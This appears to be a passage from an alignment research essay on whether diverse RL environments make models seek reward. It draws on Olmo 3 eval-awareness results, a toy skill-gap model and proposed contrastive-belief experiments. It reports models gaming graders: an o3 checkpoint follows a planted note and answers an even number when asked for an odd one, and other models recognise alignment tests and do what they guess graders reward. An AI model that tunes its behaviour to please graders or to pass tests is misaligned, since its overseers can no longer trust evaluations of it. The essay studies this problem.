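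Olmo does seem to become more aware of tests during this stage. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* found that Olmo's tendency to mention being tested rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with the final RL. It also cites a finding that about three more weeks of this RL roughly doubled the tendency. A model can notice a test without trying to please the grader, so this doesn't contradict the null result.

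The Olmo result is evidence against the idea that any RL with automatic grading makes a model seek reward. Meinke thinks current models have converged on reward-seeking, which may be true of the largest commercial training runs but apparently not of every model. The result doesn't refute the idea of a critical level of diversity, because Olmo's training may have been below it. But until someone estimates that level in advance, a supporter of the idea can explain both results after the fact, as with Herd's proposal.

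### What if the grader rewards the right behavior?

The o3 run rewarded capabilities, whereas alignment training can reward honesty and care directly. If the grader in alignment training is accurate, a model that seeks reward and a model that means well get the same score. The skill gap is then zero, so under the first equation of the toy model, more alignment situations of this kind would neither create reward-seeking nor remove it.

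The rest of the training could still create reward-seeking. Suppose 5 of 100 environments are for alignment, in line with the 5 percent share in OpenAI's beneficial-trait run, and reward-seeking earns 0.1 more than the alternative in the other 95. If the tendency transfers fully and is equally common everywhere, the five would need an average skill gap of −1.9 to cancel that advantage. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't go below −1. Under these assumptions, a small share of alignment data can't counteract a widespread advantage, however well that data is graded.

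Real graders are also imperfect. If a grader likes answers that merely sound principled, a model that guesses this will earn more reward. But a reward-seeking model can also guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards following instructions. Training would penalize this mistake, which might make the model care more about the danger or might only teach it to guess better what the grader rewards.

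Højmark and colleagues doubt that a broader training distribution will be enough to remove reward-seeking, because they see a real possibility that the model will instead get better at guessing what the grader wants. A developer could try to separate following the intended rule from pleasing the grader by planting false information about the grader and rewarding the model for ignoring it. In one of the team's examples, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but saw a note that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. Training could easily correct that answer. But in other examples, models recognized the conflict as a test and did what this training would reward, siding with users, because they thought the real grader would want this.

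Hiding information about graders may also cause problems. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, favors removing what models know about specific training environments and tests, which makes it harder for models to recognize them. But removing general knowledge about grading could backfire. A model that currently follows automatic graders to the letter might lose the ability to tell graded tasks from ordinary ones, and start taking people's requests too literally as well. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but the possibility shows how hard it is to predict which motive an intervention will strengthen.

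Training before RL may offer more control. In the worked case, reducing the initial share of reward-seeking from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raised the critical number of environments about tenfold. Demonstrations and documents that explain good behavior could help lower that share, because they can show a model reasoning about the landlord's consent instead of a score. Variety alone can't do this. But if later RL used enough environments and kept rewarding attention to the grader, a lower initial share would only postpone the problem.

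Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI's beneficial-trait training improved results on most of their independent evaluations. But a model that had learned that graders like honesty and caution would probably improve on many of them too, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the model learned to care about the traits. The contrastive-belief test could help by teaching both the trait-trained model and the baseline that graders reward task completion. If the trait-trained model then stayed honest while the baseline became less honest, the trait training would have taught the model more than how to please graders.

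A direct test of variety would start from one checkpoint and train copies on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments with the same total compute. Half the runs would use accurate graders and half would use graders with known flaws. Researchers would measure the skill gap in each environment before training and apply the contrastive-belief test afterwards. *Physics of RL* suggests using supervised fine-tuning to make reward-seeking common enough to study in small models, then checking whether reward-seeking needs less of this fine-tuning to prevail when there are more environments.

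If variety itself promotes reward-seeking, a model's sensitivity to the grader should rise with the number of training environments wherever attending to the grader earns more reward. With accurate graders, sensitivity should stay about the same because the skill gap would be close to zero. If it rose there too, even good alignment data would risk promoting reward-seeking. If it fell, varied alignment training would be teaching the model something that competes with pleasing the grader, and developers would have a reason to collect more varied alignment data.
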